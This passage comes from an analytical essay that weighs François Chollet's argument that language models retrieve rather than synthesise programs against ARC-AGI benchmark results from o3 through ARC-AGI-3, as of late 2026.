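Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o for a Python function along with the answer. The functions worked for every shift, although the model's own answers were often wrong. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the code. Even so, the model could retrieve a function that works for any shift, which is the general algorithm that Chollet said models lacked, but it couldn't carry out that algorithm reliably.

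Reasoning models narrowed the gap further. Developers train these language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Its accuracy still depended on probability, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

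In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to encode two nonsense words with a shift of 3. It failed all five times, usually because one or two letters were wrong or out of order. Three is one of the most familiar shifts, so a missing program can't explain these failures. All of these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the scores show that by early 2025, mistakes in carrying out a procedure could look like a failure to generalize.

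### Whether compression leads to general rules

Patel argued that larger models learn more general ways of reasoning, since GPT-4 could solve school arithmetic problems that GPT-2 couldn't. Chollet answered that GPT-4 had more skills but the same degree of generalization, though he gave no measurement to support this. He accepted that larger models have more building blocks to reuse, so they can learn new patterns from less data as long as those patterns resemble ones they have already learned.

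That sounds like greater intelligence by Chollet's definition, which is skill-acquisition efficiency. His best defence is that the building blocks count as priors, so his formula would deduct them. But nobody can calculate the deduction, so this defence fits his theory without supporting it.

Patel then turned to grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, starts to solve examples it hasn't seen. Chollet explained it with the minimum description length principle, the idea that the shortest program that fits the data will generalize best. He described grokking as memorization plus regularization, a pressure towards simpler solutions, and agreed that this produces real generalization.

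Patel asked why compression should stop at rules for single skills, when more of it might produce rules that cover many skills and eventually a general ability to learn. Chollet accepted that models generalize to some extent because they have to compress. He said they are still "intrinsically limited" because a model is a big curve, and a curve allows only local generalization, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind. His account of compression doesn't imply this limit, so the argument depends entirely on his claim about curves.

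Patel's other example was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Patel said the language wasn't in the training data. Chollet said he would assume the model had reused a suitable template from its vast training data. He added that if models could really learn this well, they would do well on ARC.

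The training data might well contain a general template for translating with a grammar book. But the model would still have to fill it with hundreds of new words and rules, and Chollet offered no evidence that the model did only that. If a template can be that general, it's hard to say what result would count against the retrieval theory. His appeal to ARC is also weaker than it seems, because models struggled with large grids whether or not the rule was new.

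*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary by someone who mostly sides with Chollet, leaves open who won this exchange. The commentator finds it odd that a model could learn to translate the language and still fail at ARC.

### Curves, searches and a mixture of both

Chollet's argument about curves contrasts two kinds of machine learning:

| | Deep learning | Discrete program search |
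|---|---|---|
| Model | A smooth curve with adjustable parameters | A graph of explicit operations, much like a Python program |
| Learning method | Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error | Trying combinations of operations until one fits |
| Data needed | Many examples, covering the situations densely | One or two examples |
| Computation needed | Relatively little, because the error shows which way to adjust | A great deal, because the number of combinations explodes |

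This describes what each method is good at, but it doesn't prove that a language model can't do program synthesis. Even if a single pass through the network amounts to evaluating a curve, a model that writes out its steps makes many passes, and each token it writes becomes part of the next input. A limit on what the model can do in one pass therefore needn't apply to the whole process. The asterisk experiment shows how much the written tokens can matter, since GPT-4 could decode words with the written letters to build on but not without them.

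Chollet didn't treat the limit as certain. Patel suggested that the middle layers of a model might search for programs and combine them. Chollet said this was possible, but that such a model should be able to solve ARC puzzles. So his case rested on test results as well as on his argument about curves.

Chollet also thought that people always mix retrieval and synthesis, and that even a mathematician proving a theorem relies on intuitions from earlier proofs. When Patel pointed out that a brain must also physically just activate the right circuits, Chollet replied that it was "a matter of degree".

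Later in the interview he said that the two approaches are the same thing at different ends of a spectrum. Jack Cole's fine-tuned model, with millions of vector programs and very shallow recombination, is at one end, and discrete program search, with few basic operations and very deep recombination, is at the other. He also said that Cole's fine-tuning is effectively a form of program synthesis. But fine-tuning adjusts a curve by gradient descent, so if it counts as synthesis, being a curve can't be what prevents a model from synthesizing programs.

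The version of his argument based on search depth is easier to defend. In this version, a system that can recombine its stored programs only shallowly will fail on tasks that need deep recombination, however many programs it has. Shallow and deep recombination differ in degree, and researchers can test the claim by giving models new tasks that combine an increasing number of familiar steps.

Chollet proposes a discrete program search guided by deep learning, which would limit the number of combinations the search had to try. One neural network would predict the most promising next step, and another would estimate whether a half-finished program was worth continuing. The programs' building blocks could be ordinary algorithms or neural networks. Chess players do something similar when they pick a few good moves by intuition and check them by calculation. Ryan Greenblatt's ARC method used a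 crude form of this division, in which GPT-4o generated whole programs and a computer checked them against the demonstrations.

Patel said his friends in AI expected a simpler solution, in which developers use reinforcement learning to encourage the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Chollet's intuition was that deliberate reasoning was the hard part and needed a new architecture, but he called this an empirical question.

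## What AI systems did on the tests from o3 to December 2026

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year, and he would discount a score that came from practice on masses of similar puzzles. He called adapting at test time "everything" and rejected the idea that it was a straightforward addition to a large model.

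### o3 and the first test

OpenAI passed the 80% mark six months later. In a December 2024 post for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet reported that the reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with 6 samples per task. With 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. He estimated that the 6-sample setting cost about $20 a task, and ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates roughly tenfold.

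OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training tasks. These tasks are meant to teach the format, and 300 is far fewer than the millions Chollet had warned about. But he couldn't tell how much the training had helped, because he had no version of o3 without it for comparison.

Chollet called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He said o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The model still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

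OpenAI hadn't published how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought for each task while a second model judged which ones were promising, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through chess moves. He regards a chain of thought as a program in plain language, so if he was right, o3 was doing program synthesis and came close to his proposed hybrid.

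The guess assumes a more complex mechanism than the result requires. Patel's friends had expected reinforcement learning on ordinary chains of thought to be enough, and a model trained that way can try an idea, detect a mistake and start again within a single chain of thought. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) quote Claude Opus 4.5 correcting itself this way on a puzzle, and they too interpret the chain of thought as a program.

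o3 was a language model with further training, so under the ordinary meaning of "language model", Chollet's doubt proved wrong in half the time he had allowed. He could defend it only by treating o3 as a new kind of system.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grids and unstated rules but requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds on the first test. At least two untrained people solved each task.

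| Date | System | Score | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | Private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | Semi-private |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Semi-private |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | Private |

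The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), and the later figures for commercial systems come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the last contest, whose results the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the contest, and three other teams also passed 85%.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had judged that high accuracy on these puzzles was now mostly an engineering problem, while high efficiency still needed new science. Contest systems have to run offline with tightly limited computing, so the four teams' results largely closed the efficiency gap within a year. Either the contest produced the new science, or efficiency was mostly an engineering problem too.

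The successful systems resemble Chollet's hybrid to different degrees. NVARC generated synthetic puzzles and further trained a language model with 4 billion weights on each test task, much as Jack Cole's team had done. Poetiq's harness is closer to the hybrid. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how a language model writes code for each task, and the system runs the code, checks it, fixes errors and combines several independent runs. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to about $31 a task.

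*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search that Case and Danger built without a neural network. The search solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for far less than a cent each. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which supports Chollet's view that program search and neural networks have different strengths.

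Faisal credits the progress of 2026 to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which also fits Chollet's proposal. But the best commercial models scored higher than the contest winner, and ARC Prize doesn't add a program search to them. Their developers may run tools that outsiders can't see, but the scores are not evidence that a model needs a separate program search to solve these puzzles.

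CompressARC, a much smaller system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, poses a problem for Chollet's argument about curves. It is a network with only 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains by gradient descent on a single puzzle, with no other data. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It has no stored programs to retrieve, and it learns from a handful of examples, which Chollet had thought gradient descent did poorly. But its designers built in helpful assumptions about grids, so in his terms it has strong priors.

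### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told the controls, the rules or the goal. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The designers required every game to be new, and their test for this resembles Chollet's 2019 definition. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They made 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, and deliberately made the semi-private and private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it.

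The score compares the number of actions the AI agent takes on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, taken from people playing for the first time:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level's score can't exceed 115%, unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first at human speed would score about 7%. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the leading models scored 0.5% or less, which means they made almost no progress.

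Of the three tests, this one comes closest to Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience a system uses. But it doesn't lower the score for priors or for thinking between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
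| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By the measure ARC Prize had chosen, a model now learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than people, though not more cheaply. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game.

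### Why memory changed the score

The two columns differ in what information the model retains. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's record of its reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The adapter contains no advice about the games.

Remembering matters because the player has to discover everything. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move, apart from a few notes, would keep repeating experiments. OpenAI had run into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

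ARC Prize replied that it tests every company's models without provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to publish the standard score, but the adapter score is more relevant to Chollet's argument. His 2019 definition lets a skill program keep working memory, and a system that keeps losing its memory may fail for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Memory loss wasn't the only limit on scores, though, because the best score with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

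A harness can also contain its designer's ideas about how to play. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that the model could see the grids well enough and that the strategy came from the harness.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) instead argues that perception holds agents back. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, and on those it typically needed 77% as many actions as the human baseline. So it played well once it had understood a level. The question of whether models fail to reason or fail to read the grid, which arose with earlier versions of the test, arose again with the third.

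### Whether training came to cover the tests

Chollet attributes many of the high scores to the tests no longer being new. He and his colleagues believe this happened to some extent with the first two versions. Their evidence is a passage of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize had sent the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, so the model had almost certainly trained on ARC data.

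Chollet had already warned that enough practice puzzles could cover the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could now automate this by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that worked.

The colour code is weak evidence that this happened. Anyone can download the public tasks with their colours, and knowing that 3 means green does little to help a model find a task's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

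Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, and several other models show a similar gap. Their skill at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles evidently wasn't a general ability to handle new tasks, although ARC-AGI-3's games also require memory and exploration.

However, the leading models passed both tests, and the hidden games were meant to be unlike anything public. A leak through the companies' own testing is possible but can't be the whole explanation, because Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, which uses the private games and offline systems, with 72.56%. Developers could also have trained on many invented games. Nobody outside the companies can rule this out, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each new game, so this would be weaker preparation than Chollet described in 2024.

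Chollet and colleagues also argue more broadly that the reasoning of current models is bound to their knowledge. They say the models work reliably where training covers the subject and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. This contrast is exaggerated, since Chollet himself told Patel in 2024 that effective reasoning needs memory.

### Whether the models build new programs

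Kamradt's post also describes how GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a symbolic shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. That looks very much like program synthesis. Notes alone can mislead, since a model may not act on what it writes, but GPT-6 Astra also played more efficiently than most people.

Some harnesses have the model write its program out as code. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as executable code, test the code against what had happened so far, and plan with it. A program that correctly predicts the next frame of an unfamiliar game is good evidence that the model worked out how the game behaves. However, this method was built into the harness, and the public games are the easier ones.

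Tufa Labs' entry needed less guidance. ARC Prize (2026) describes the mid-year version as a small open model that writes and runs Python as it plays. The team found that the model did worse with their hand-built tools than when it improvised.

*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), by Beger, Yi and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group, gives a reason for caution about judging models by accuracy alone. Models had to give both the answer and the rule for simple ARC-style puzzles, each built around one concept. When the grids were text, some models matched human accuracy, but even the best stated the intended rule much less often than people did. Many of their rules relied on superficial features that happened to fit. When the grids were images, accuracy fell sharply, although the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it.

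So a model can produce a correct grid without fully understanding the puzzle, or understand the puzzle better than its wrong grid suggests. But even when a model's rule is superficial, the model still had to find one that fit an unfamiliar puzzle. The study, which tested models from 2025, is stronger evidence against humanlike abstraction than for retrieval.

There is also evidence from mathematics, outside the tests. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer checked line by line. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. According to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely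 new construction.

Nobody had written this proof before, so the model could not have retrieved it. It must have combined known pieces in a new way, which is how Chollet defined synthesis in 2024. The proof fits his later claim better, since mathematics has a huge literature and its proofs can be checked exactly. It is also weak evidence about efficiency, because a system could reach such a result through an enormous number of attempts.

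### Whether reasoning models are a different kind of system

Chollet can accept all of this and still maintain that he was right about the models of 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this position, describing language models without test-time adaptation as limited to memorizing and blending patterns. It reports that even the newest of these models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and it credits reasoning at test time with giving models their first real ability to handle new tasks.

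The large difference between the two kinds of model supports Chollet, and he was right in 2024 that test-time adaptation was the important thing models lacked. But the boundary between the two kinds is less sharp than he suggests, because Greenblatt scored 50% with an unmodified GPT-4o.

This defence also requires Chollet to give up his argument about curves. A reasoning model is a curve too, and its weights usually stay frozen while it works, so if it can build new programs, being a curve doesn't prevent a model from doing so.

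The foundation's page for ARC Prize's October 2026 summit, where Chollet gave the opening remarks, describes leading AI systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". That fairly describes a model that writes and runs code. But a language model still determines which code to write, and Chollet had expected deliberate reasoning to need a new architecture.

### Invention and the moving target

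In the spring of 2026, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score went from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, so by his standard this was real progress.

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The organizers said that in 2026 AI had worked exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. That does not show whether AI can come up with the ideas and questions needed to state a problem formally.

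Critics can fairly complain that the target changes each time a model reaches it. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts this, explaining that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so the test has to change as the gap does. Chollet gave a stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

This answer is consistent as a claim about AGI, since a system can pass one test and still have a gap that shows when it fails another. But it defends the retrieval argument poorly, because Chollet offered ARC in 2024 as evidence of how language models work, and a new test of something else can't restore that evidence once models pass the old one.

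ARC-AGI-4 may also fit poorly with Chollet's criterion that AI will have reached general intelligence when no tasks remain that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people can solve a grid puzzle or learn a small game, but few regularly produce ideas that nobody has had before. If ordinary people struggle with the new tasks, a model's failure on them won't reveal the gap he described.
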